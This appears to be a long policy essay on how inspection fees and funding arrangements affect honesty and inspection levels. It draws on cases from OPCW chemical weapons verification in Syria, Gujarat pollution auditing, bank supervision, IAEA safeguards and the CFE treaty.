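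After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities promised to cooperate. But they told the OPCW that they didn't know what their predecessors had left undeclared, according to its report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (July 2025). Besides the declared sites, inspectors had a list of more than 100 suspected locations, many of them possibly damaged or dangerous.

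In May 2026, inspectors working with Syrian officials found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) still listed 19 open problems that month. It also described a Syrian army investigation into how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

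Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. In November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria then announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

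Foreign donors paid for the inspections under Assad and after his fall, so charges can't explain why Syria became more open. The new government didn't want the weapons, and it needed good relations with the countries that wanted them gone.

The model assumes that a government knows what it has, but Syria's new government has to search to find out. A fee for everything it found would give it a reason to search less thoroughly, and it could honestly say that it knew of nothing more. Donors have so far given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's missions in Syria, not counting the earlier money for destruction. The OPCW estimates that it needs another €12.5 million for 2027.

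Libya and Syria are poor tests of the laboratory case. Both hid usable weapons, and Syria did not have to pay the fee. If a government had left a disused warehouse off its list to avoid a charge, other countries might never have found out. Domestic regulators provide better evidence on such smaller decisions because they deal with many firms and sometimes change how they charge.

### Fishing observers in Alaska

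Observers on fishing boats off Alaska record what the crew catches, including the fish it throws back. The National Marine Fisheries Service, a US agency, uses their data to decide when a fishery has reached its limit. Before 2013, boats of 125 feet or more in the main groundfish fisheries had to carry an observer whenever they fished. Boats between 60 and 125 feet had to carry one on 30 per cent of their fishing days in each quarter, and smaller boats carried none. Owners hired observers from approved private companies for somewhat under $400 a day.

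The owner of a medium-sized boat could choose which days to pay for an observer. A boat that fished 100 days a year needed an observer on 30 of them, which cost about $12,000 at $400 a day. Owners had no reason to pay for more than the minimum, and they had good reason to take observers on short trips or to places where they expected to throw back few fish. Because the rules counted calendar days, a crew could also haul in one net just before midnight and another just after, and count two observed days.

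If owners chose convenient days, the data would misrepresent the rest of the fishing. In a 2011 study, Craig Faunce and Steven Barbeaux, scientists at the agency, compared landings with and without observers. They found signs both that observers were on unusual trips and that crews fished differently when someone was watching, either of which would bias the data.

In 2013 the agency changed the system for most boats that didn't need an observer on every trip. Boat owners and fish buyers now shared a fee of 1.25 per cent of the value of the catch, whether or not an observer had been aboard. The agency used the money to hire observers and assigned them at random. It also extended the system to halibut boats and many boats under 60 feet, which had never carried observers before.

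Owners now paid no extra fee for an additional observed day. The owner of a boat that landed $500,000 of fish shared a $6,250 fee with the buyers, however often the boat carried an observer. The new fee gave owners only a weak reason to under-report their catch, since hiding $10,000 worth of fish would save $125. The catch was also easier to check, because the buyer reported it too.

Random assignment made the observed trips more representative, but the agency could afford fewer of them. Each observed day cost the agency roughly $1,000 in the early years, partly because observers now had to travel to small ports at short notice. In the first year, observers covered about 15 per cent of trips by the larger boats in the scheme. A conservation-minded tour company sued over the lower coverage, and in 2014 a federal judge ruled that the agency hadn't properly considered whether it would still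 get reliable data. The agency later raised the fee to 1.65 per cent.

The reform offers some support for separating the charge from the number of inspections. But it changed who chose the trips as well as who paid, and the first change probably mattered more. Boats that had to carry an observer on every trip kept paying by the day after 2013. The old payment rule did much less harm for these boats because they couldn't avoid the charge by picking convenient days. Random assignment didn't stop crews from changing their behaviour while an observer was aboard, and the agency's later reviews still found some differences between observed and unobserved trips.

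### Hourly fees for reactor designers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills reactor developers by the hour for reviewing their designs and for much of the advice its staff give before a company applies for a licence. The NRC wants companies to seek advice early, because safety problems are cheaper to fix before a design is finished, but the hourly charge gives a company with little money a reason to wait.

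Congress accepted this argument in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors both before and after an application. From October 2025 the reduced rate was $148 and the standard rate was $318. For 2,000 hours of early discussions, a company would pay $296,000 instead of $636,000. The lower rate covers the pay and benefits of the staff who do the work, while taxpayers now cover the agency's overheads. This is close to what Polinsky and Shavell recommend, since a company pays only for the costs that its own case adds.

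Nobody has a list of the companies that the old rate kept away, and the evidence that it did so comes mostly from developers and their supporters, who had an interest in lower fees. More than ten developers were in early discussions with the NRC before Congress acted. Some had help with the cost, including TerraPower and X-energy, whose demonstration projects the Department of Energy had agreed to co-fund.

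The fees were also small compared with the cost of designing a reactor. NuScale, the first company to get NRC approval for a small modular reactor design, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application. The $636,000 for early discussions would be about 0.1 per cent of that. That fee could still matter to a new company with a few million dollars and no finished design, and such a company would learn most from talking to the regulator.

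The effect of the cut will be hard to measure because demand for electricity was rising at the same time, and because in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines for its reviews and cap the hourly fees it could collect for each. Once a company reaches such a cap, it can ask the regulator more questions without paying more.

A reactor developer can't build without a licence from the NRC, so the fee mainly affects when it makes contact. Timing also matters to the IAEA, which wants governments to send it design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, so that it can plan inspections before construction starts. Under collective funding, a government that sends its plans early pays no more than one that sends them late.

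## Whether inspectors paid by the inspected become lenient

Opponents of charging the inspected party fear that inspectors will go easy on the states that pay them. Even a complete declaration is of little use if inspectors overlook problems in it. The fear is based mostly on private markets, where a company hires its own auditor and can replace it the next year.

### What "who pays" can mean

The question of who pays an inspector can be about whose money it is, who chooses the inspector, or whether the inspector's future income depends on pleasing the payer. A company that hires an auditor provides the money, chooses the auditor, and decides whether to hire it again, but a treaty can separate these roles. For example, a state might owe an inspectorate the same fee whatever its inspectors find, while the inspectorate chooses the inspectors.

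Suppose an inspector cares only about money and has found a violation. The inspector will report it if:

*dR* < *cP*

Here *R* is the future profit from the client, *d* is how much an unfavorable report lowers the chance of keeping that client, *c* is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *P* is what the inspector would then lose.

If a client is worth €100,000 in future profit and a bad report cuts the chance of keeping it from 90 to 40 per cent, reporting honestly costs the inspector €50,000 on average. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure and a €400,000 loss if exposed, lying costs only €20,000 on average, so the inspector lies. More frequent checks could change this, since lying would cost €80,000 if the chance of exposure were 20 per cent. Another remedy is to stop the client from choosing the inspector or cutting off the inspector's income. A bad report then has no effect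 on the chance of keeping the work, and even a small risk of exposure is enough to keep the inspector honest. But if a public fund paid the fee and the client still chose the inspector, the inspector would have the same reason to lie.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on these incentives. It reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

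An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

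The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the rest earned 40,000.

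Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without having warned the auditors there. The table shows the results for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors who invent a reading have good reason to put it just under the legal limit, where it looks believable and causes no trouble.

| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Old system | New system |
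|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings across all the pollutants as within the limits, but the engineers found 56 per cent. The new system reduced this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

At least part of the improvement came from firms reporting differently under the new system, rather than from hiring more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system.

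About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

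The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's record, since honest reports reduced pollution where factories had reason to fear punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times.

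### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. In the formula, random assignment reduced *d*, repeat checks raised *c*, and the accuracy bonus raised *P*.

Factories in the new system no longer paid for their audits, but they also lost the power to choose their auditors, so the experiment can't show that changing the source of the money made auditors more honest. The central pool came from funds raised for the study, and nobody tested what would happen if factories had to pay into it.

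Duflo and colleagues found that pollution reported by auditors in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, while reports under the old system stayed about the same. The bonuses probably caused the jump, but something else could have changed at the same time. Repeat checks also seem to have helped, because audit firms reported more accurately on factories under the old system when engineers had recently checked one of the firms' clients.

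Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. An audit firm that worked under both systems had the extra income no matter which factory it audited, yet it reported more honestly only under the new system. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Random assignment has a similar weakness, since a factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose.

The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they called the calculation tentative. They warned that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

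### Random auditors for Italian towns

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of letting the audited party choose its auditor. Until 2011, mayors could choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. The government then introduced random assignment, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. Because the terms ended at different times, researchers could compare towns that had already switched with towns that hadn't.

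Vannutelli (2022, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*) found that towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt after mayors lost the power to choose their auditors, mainly because the towns raised more tax. The effect was greatest where auditors had been most likely to favour the mayor. The towns still paid their auditors, so a change in who paid can't explain the improvement. But auditors also had less reason to please the mayor in the hope of another term, so the effect of the mayor's power to choose can't be separated from the effect of expected future income.

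Random assignment may also bring in auditors who know less about the town. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the new auditors had more expertise, which suggests that independence helps less when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Similarly, at a complicated nuclear plant, an inspector who has visited for years may notice a small change that a newcomer would miss.

### Bond ratings after 1974

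Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. American agencies used to charge investors for these ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's charged the issuers while S&P still charged investors.

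*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from S&P and Moody's. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. It gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, which were those likely to bring in higher fees or those with lower credit quality.

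The higher ratings could reflect either leniency or greater accuracy. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a company has more opportunity to share private information with a rating agency when the two have a contract. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. If companies had merely bought better ratings, the ratings should have become worse at predicting defaults.

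Both studies accept that ratings became more favourable, but they disagree about whether the earlier ratings were too harsh. Private information could explain the rise for weaker companies, since investors may have known too little about them. It is less clear why private information would raise ratings more for bonds that brought in higher fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The gap was wider when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

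Charging investors for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards that investor's position. They did so less when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Similarly, under a requester-pays treaty rule, inspectors might be too ready to find a violation if the accusing state also chose them.

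### Bank supervisors that live on fees

Many regulators charge the companies they regulate. The OECD reports that half of all regulators are funded entirely by fees. It also says that no source of funding is right or wrong everywhere. In a study of 90 bank supervisors, *Who pays for banking supervision?* found that central banks are more likely to use public money and separate authorities are more likely to charge banks. These regulators usually choose their own examiners, so they resemble a treaty inspectorate more than Gujarat's auditors do.

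Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, reported that American banks that paid higher fees to their supervisors received more lenient supervision and took more risk. The study was still a working paper in 2017, but its result suggests that setting a fee schedule in advance does not remove the incentive to be lenient. American banks can change supervisors, so an agency that is strict with a large bank risks losing that bank's fees.

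The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that supervised savings banks, had an especially strong conflict of interest. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's income in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008. A US Senate investigation later found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the agency had done little to make the bank correct them. Any leniency therefore came after the examiners had found the problems, when senior officials decided what to do.

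*The death of a regulator* found that after Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, the agencies that replaced it supervised its former banks more strictly. Many of those banks moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which also gets its funding from bank fees. Supervision could therefore become stricter without public money replacing the fees.

State-chartered banks allow a more direct comparison, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of them and only the state supervisor charges a fee. Seru reports in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The research attributes this difference mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources, although fees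 might seem the obvious explanation. It found no evidence that supervisors were lenient to help themselves, for example to get jobs at the banks later.

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. *Supranational supervision* found that national supervisors had favoured larger banks and that the ECB removed this bias. The ECB charges banks for its supervision, but a large bank can't choose its old national supervisor instead. However, banks' own risk models became less informative under central supervision.

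### Inspectors assigned by a secretariat

A treaty body that charges inspected states is more like the ECB than an auditor in Gujarat. The OPCW's secretariat chooses the inspectors, and the 1998 decision sets how a possessor's bill is calculated. The money goes to the organisation, and inspectors earn the same salary whatever they find. If they report that shells are missing, the state still owes money for the visit and may have to pay for more visits. An inspectorate that wanted more income would therefore have a reason to find problems.

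The inspected state still has some influence. It can pay late, as several possessors of chemical weapons did, and it can lobby the organisation's senior staff. A late payment does more harm if the organisation relies on it for salaries. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring states to pay a deposit and the organisation to keep enough money in reserve to continue inspections when a state doesn't pay.

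States that pay no inspection fee can also influence who inspects them. Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country. This happened even though the inspections were funded collectively and Iran was not paying for each visit. A limit on how many inspectors a state can refuse would address the problem more directly than collective funding.

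Argentina and Brazil have a joint inspectorate for their nuclear plants, called ABACC. The two countries provide all of its funding, but inspectors from each country check only the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects the plants, so it could discover if the two countries were going easy on each other.

The repeat checks in Gujarat would be harder to copy under most treaties. The engineers could return to a factory and take another sample within days, but a government may have moved equipment before a second team arrives, and every extra visit adds to the host's costs. A second team could recheck a random sample of measurements that don't change quickly, such as the amount of plutonium in a sealed store. The inspectorate could also send samples to several laboratories without naming the country of origin. These checks would be useful under any payment rule, because inspectors can make mistakes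 or face political pressure even when their income is secure.

### Pressure from large contributors

Collective funding can also make inspectors depend on a state they inspect. Between 2018 and 2020, the yearly US contribution to the OPCW's common budget was 4 to 42 times its bill for inspections of its own weapons and facilities. If the United States had wanted gentler inspections, withholding that contribution would have been a much stronger threat than refusing to pay the inspection bill.

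A large contributor can also put pressure on an organisation's leaders. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. The next director-general had good reason to worry about offending the United States, though the case does not show that inspectors became more lenient.

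Donors gain another kind of influence when they earmark money for a particular purpose. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) found that earmarking made development aid projects perform worse, largely because the donors' reporting requirements took up staff time. In *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) review other research that links better performance to greater independence from member states. In one of these studies, Lall (2017) found that organisations with more freedom in practice tended to perform better.

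These studies concern the speed and cost of aid projects rather than the leniency of inspections, but they show that donors can restrict an organisation's work without controlling its whole budget. At an inspectorate, a donor is more likely to influence where inspectors look than what they report. If rich countries pay for extra inspections of their rivals but not of their friends, the programme as a whole is biased even if each inspection is honest. Funding verification in general is less likely to cause this bias than funding inspections of one country, although some urgent work, such as the OPCW's missions in Syria, might not happen without earmarked contributions.

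The UN inspections in Iraq show that using the inspected state's money can make inspectors more independent. During the 1990s, the first inspection commission relied heavily on staff whom governments lent to it and continued to pay. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on the Iraqi government. The commission that replaced it hired its own staff as UN employees and paid them from 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue, which went into a UN-controlled account. Iraq couldn't choose the inspectors or stop their pay while it kept selling oil through the UN.

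When inspections resumed in November 2002, the new commission criticised Iraq for failing to answer questions about its old weapons programmes, but found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American search teams also found none after the 2003 invasion, so leniency does not explain why the inspectors found none.

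## Whether collective funding leads to too many inspections

Under collective funding, a government that votes for more inspections pays only part of what they cost. A member with a 25 per cent share of the common budget pays €12,500 towards a €50,000 inspection, while a member at the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent pays 50 cents. If the inspection is in another country, neither pays any of the host's costs. Critics of collective funding therefore expect overinspection, with members requesting inspections that aren't worth their full cost.

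### Who votes for one more inspection

A government that considers only its own costs and benefits will vote for another inspection if:

*v* > *sc* + *qh*

Here *v* is what the inspection is worth to that government, *s* is its share of the budget, *c* is the agency's cost, *q* is the chance that the inspectors come to its territory, and *h* is the host cost. The inspection is worth having for the members as a group only if its total value to them is more than *c* + *h*.

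In the earlier example of three states, A has a nuclear plant, B is its neighbour and C is further away. Each inspection costs the agency €50,000 and A €20,000, and the group does best with three a year. Suppose the states choose the number by majority vote and the inspectors can make at most four.

| Budget shares (A, B, C) | A wants | B wants | C wants | Majority result | Gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
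| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | €85,000 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | €65,000 |
| 15%, 25%, 60% | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | €55,000 |

When A pays 60 per cent of the budget, the fourth inspection costs C €5,000 and is worth €10,000 to it, so C votes for it, even though the inspection costs €70,000 in total and is worth only €50,000 to the group. When C pays 60 per cent, each inspection costs it €30,000, so C votes for only one and the group misses two that were worth having. Collective funding can therefore produce too few inspections as well as too many. The result depends on whether the state with the deciding vote has a smaller share of the full cost than of the benefit.

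State A votes against every inspection in all three cases, mainly because of its host costs. If the states divided the full €70,000 by Lindahl's rule and refunded A's host costs, all three states would vote for exactly three inspections.

The OPCW and the IAEA usually settle their budgets by consensus rather than by a bare majority. Consensus gives hosts and large contributors more power than they have in the example and makes overinspection less likely.

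### The dispute over general chemical plants

The OPCW inspects plants that handle chemicals on the convention's three schedules, which list poison gases and their ingredients. It also inspects general chemical plants, which make ordinary products but have equipment that a government might be able to use for weapons. In 2010 the OPCW had money for 125 inspections of general plants. There were about 5,000 such plants, more than 2,000 of them in China and India.

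Horner's *CWC Members Debate Inspection Distribution* describes the argument over the number for 2011. Western countries wanted 128, while China, India and others objected. Members settled on 127 and cut one inspection of plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses, leaving 29.

Each inspection of a general plant cost about $10,000, so the two sides were $30,000 apart in a total budget of about $100 million. India, at its UN rate of about 0.5 per cent, would have paid $160 of that difference, and the United States would have paid $6,600. Jorge Lomónaco, Mexico's representative and a former chairman of the Executive Council, said the debate had been going on for about ten years and was "not about expenditure".

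The request for more visits came from countries that paid most of the budget, while China and India, which objected, paid less than 4 per cent between them. If small budget shares caused overinspection, we would expect the members that paid least to ask for more visits.

Host costs explain the objections a little better, because China and India had over 40 per cent of the plants. If inspectors had chosen plants at random and a visit had cost the host $5,000, one more inspection would have cost the two countries together an average of $2,000 as hosts and less than $400 in contributions. But $2,000 is also a trivial sum for a large government. The convention already limits the burden. A visit to a general plant lasts no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year of its general and Schedule 3 plants combined. Even with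 these limits, the OPCW marked its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, an average of about 18 a year since 1997.

The objectors complained that inspectors were visiting the wrong plants. Cuba, speaking for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, wanted inspections to follow a "hierarchy of risk". Lomónaco explained that this would mean more visits to plants with listed chemicals and fewer to general ones. Supporters of the increase could reply that even with 127 visits a year, inspectors would visit the average general plant only once in 39 years.

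Some bargaining may also have taken place. At the same meeting, China and the non-aligned countries expressed "grave concern" that the United States and Russia would miss the deadline for destroying their weapons. Governments that had no such weapons may have been reluctant to accept more inspections of their factories while the two largest possessors were running late.

### Inspection numbers since 2011

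Inspections of general plants rose by a third between 2011 and 2018, then fell sharply during the pandemic. The figures up to 2023 come from the OPCW's budget for 2024 and 2025 (OPCW, 2023), and those for 2024 come from its annual report for that year (OPCW, 2025).

| Year | General plants | All industry inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 169 | 241 |
| 2019 | 169 | 241 |
| 2020 | 55 | 82 |
| 2021 | 38 | 80 |
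| 2022 | 110 | 180 |
| 2023 (planned) | 130 | 200 |
| 2024 | 137 | 200 |

The increase before the pandemic went against what the objectors had wanted in 2010. Inspections of Schedule 3 plants fell from a planned 29 in 2011 to 19 in 2018 and 10 in 2024, while general plants accounted for more than two-thirds of all industry visits. In 2024 an average inspection took about 8 inspector-days at a general plant and 18 at a plant with Schedule 2 chemicals, so if some of this effort were moved back, each added Schedule 2 visit would take as much inspector time as about two visits to general plants.

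India has since become one of the members asking for more inspections, and it objected to the cut to 210 for 2026. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) describes a return to 241 as a restoration rather than an increase, and suggests covering any shortfall in 2027 with dues that other members had paid late. The figure covers all industry inspections, so India could still prefer fewer visits to general plants. But most of the 241 inspections before the pandemic were at general plants, and India didn't ask for a different mix.

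The request would cost India very little. The OPCW budgeted €1.69 million for travel, interpreters and other direct costs of 130 general-plant inspections in 2024, or about €13,000 each, not counting inspectors' pay. At that price, the 31 extra visits needed to go from 210 to 241 would cost about €400,000, of which India would pay roughly €4,400. Critics expect a government to ask for too much when its share is this small. However, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports the same number, and Britain would pay almost four times as much as India. India also has a large chemical industry that would host some of the extra visits.

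OPCW members have funded fewer inspections than they said they wanted. In 2023 they called the limit of 200 temporary and expected to return to 241 in 2026, but they approved only 210 for that year. Even that number is in doubt, because Deutsch reported that the organization's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November that operations would pause in December for lack of money.

Verification has also not crowded out the OPCW's other work. Hart (2017), in *Preparing for the 4th Review Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, estimates that routine verification took more than 85 per cent of the organisation's resources when the convention entered into force and less than half by 2017. Most of that fall occurred because states were finishing the destruction of their weapons. Still, if member states had strongly wanted more inspections, they could have spent the freed money on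 industry visits, and they mostly did not.

### Inspectors in Canada, Germany and Japan

The IAEA is a better example of too much inspection in the wrong places. In the 1980s and early 1990s, it devoted roughly two-thirds of its inspection effort to Canada, West Germany and Japan, by the usual estimates. All three had large nuclear industries, but few governments seriously suspected any of them of building a bomb.

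The three countries paid about a quarter of the safeguards budget, or about $14 million of the $57 million for 1991. If the IAEA had divided the budget in proportion to inspection effort, it would have spent two-thirds, or $38 million, on these countries, and other members would have paid $24 million of that. Belgium estimated that hosts spend at least as much as the agency, so the three would also have spent at least $38 million on hosting inspections. This calculation is crude because much of the budget went on headquarters and laboratories, but it shows why these governments could complain of too many inspections even though other members paid most of the IAEA's costs of inspecting them.

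West Germany and Japan had seen the problem coming. When IAEA members negotiated the model safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971, both countries worried that inspectors would disrupt their industries and learn commercial secrets. The agreement therefore limits routine inspections. A reactor may receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, the maximum number of inspector-days is:

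30 × √*E*

*E* is the amount of nuclear material the plant holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, in units that count a kilogram of plutonium as one. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 600 inspector-days, and a plant with four times as much could receive only twice as many, up to 1,200. The limit for such a plant never falls below 450 days, however little material it has. Inspectors usually spent much less time than these limits allowed.

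Inspections were concentrated in certain places because of the IAEA's technical standards. Inspectors aimed to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before a government could turn it into a weapon. The agency applied the same standard everywhere, so inspectors went where the material was. A government on the Board couldn't simply vote for a hundred more visits to Japan on the grounds that Japan's neighbours would benefit and someone else would pay.

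Collective funding may have made the standards easier to keep, since members without nuclear plants paid little for them and hosted no inspections. But the countries with the strongest reasons to object were also among the largest contributors, and the Board kept the safeguards budget almost flat. Meanwhile, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site only about twice a year because Iraq had declared so little material. The IAEA was probably inspecting some countries too much and others too little within the same budget.

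After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA gradually changed how it used its inspectors. In 1992 it agreed with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, to stop duplicating each other's work. From 1997, countries could sign an additional protocol that gave the IAEA more information and wider access. Once the agency was satisfied that all of a country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, it could cut routine visits there, which saved more of its inspectors' time than any other change it made. For example, it could check spent reactor fuel once a year instead of every three months, with some inspections at short notice so that operators couldn't predict every visit. Japan began to benefit from this arrangement in 2004, followed by Canada and Germany.

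None of these reforms changed who paid. The number of inspections also didn't rise as the nuclear industry grew. Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, reports 2,179 inspections in 183 countries that year, about as many as the agency carried out around 1990, when it had far less material to check. By 2019 about a fifth of the inspections were in Iran, where there was much more reason for concern. Voluntary contributions paid for part of that extra work, so the governments that most wanted it covered more than their usual share.

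### When the agency pays for extras

Paragraph 15 of the model agreement gives the IAEA a reason not to ask for too much. Each side normally bears its own expenses, but the agency reimburses a state or its companies for "extraordinary expenses" they incur because of a specific agency request, if it agreed to do so beforehand. The agency also pays for any additional measurements or samples that inspectors request.

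Suppose inspectors want a fuel plant to stop a production line for a day so they can empty a tank and weigh its contents, and the stoppage would cost the company €200,000. If the company bears the loss, the inspectors have little financial reason to look for a cheaper method. If the agency has agreed to cover the loss, it must compare the €200,000 with other uses of its money, such as four more €50,000 inspections.

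The rule doesn't cover ordinary host costs, such as escorts and record-keeping, which probably make up most of what hosts spend. It also works badly when the agency has too little money, because inspectors may then give up a useful measurement. Since the agency must agree in advance, a company that cooperates first and sends the bill later may get nothing.

Under a separate rule, countries that accept safeguards without being members of the IAEA must reimburse the agency in full for its safeguards expenses there. Otherwise, a country could avoid its share of the budget by staying out of the organisation.

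### Making the requester pay

Charging whichever state requests an inspection would be a broader remedy for overinspection. In the example with three states, B and C would each pay the agency's €50,000 for every inspection of A's plant they requested. B would request the first inspection, which is worth €65,000 to it, but would gain nothing from requesting the second, which is worth exactly €50,000. C would request none, since even the first is worth only €35,000 to it. The group would therefore get one inspection instead of three. If B also had to refund A's host costs, it would pay €70,000 per inspection and request none.

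The result improves if B and C act together. The third inspection is worth €60,000 to the two of them and the fourth €40,000, so they would share the cost of only three. A partial charge would also work, although setting one for a real treaty would be mostly guesswork. If B paid €35,000 per inspection and the common budget covered the other €15,000, B would request three inspections, because the third is worth €40,000 to it and the fourth only €30,000.

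Inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) show that charging the government that requests an inspection doesn't have to reduce the number of inspections to almost zero. NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The treaty has no international inspectorate, so a government that wants to inspect another sends its own team of up to nine people and pays their salaries and their travel to the host country. The host still bears substantial costs because it provides escorts, local transport, food and lodging.

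Governments carried out several thousand inspections under the treaty. NATO members had a strong interest in knowing what the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept near their borders, and many could easily afford to send a team. They also did roughly what B and C do in the example. A NATO committee divided the available inspections among the allies so that they didn't compete for the same visits, and members shared their reports through a database. A small ally could benefit from a German inspection without paying for it, but the large allies wanted the information enough to inspect anyway.

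The treaty prevented too many inspections by limiting how many each country had to accept. Once the main reductions were over, the yearly limit for declared sites was 15 per cent of a country's "objects of verification", which were mostly military units and storage sites. A country with 100 of these had to accept no more than 15 such inspections a year, however many its neighbours were willing to pay for. An adapted version of the treaty, signed in 1999, would have raised the limit to 20 per cent, but it never entered into force because NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped taking part in the original treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. These disputes were about troops and the expansion of NATO and had little to do with the cost of inspections.

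### Inspections in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military activity on the continent. The 29 countries that now have a vote under the treaty may send observers to any station at any time, but each must pay for its own inspections. Reaching a remote station can require an icebreaker or a long flight, which makes inspecting it far more expensive than driving to inspect a barracks in Poland.

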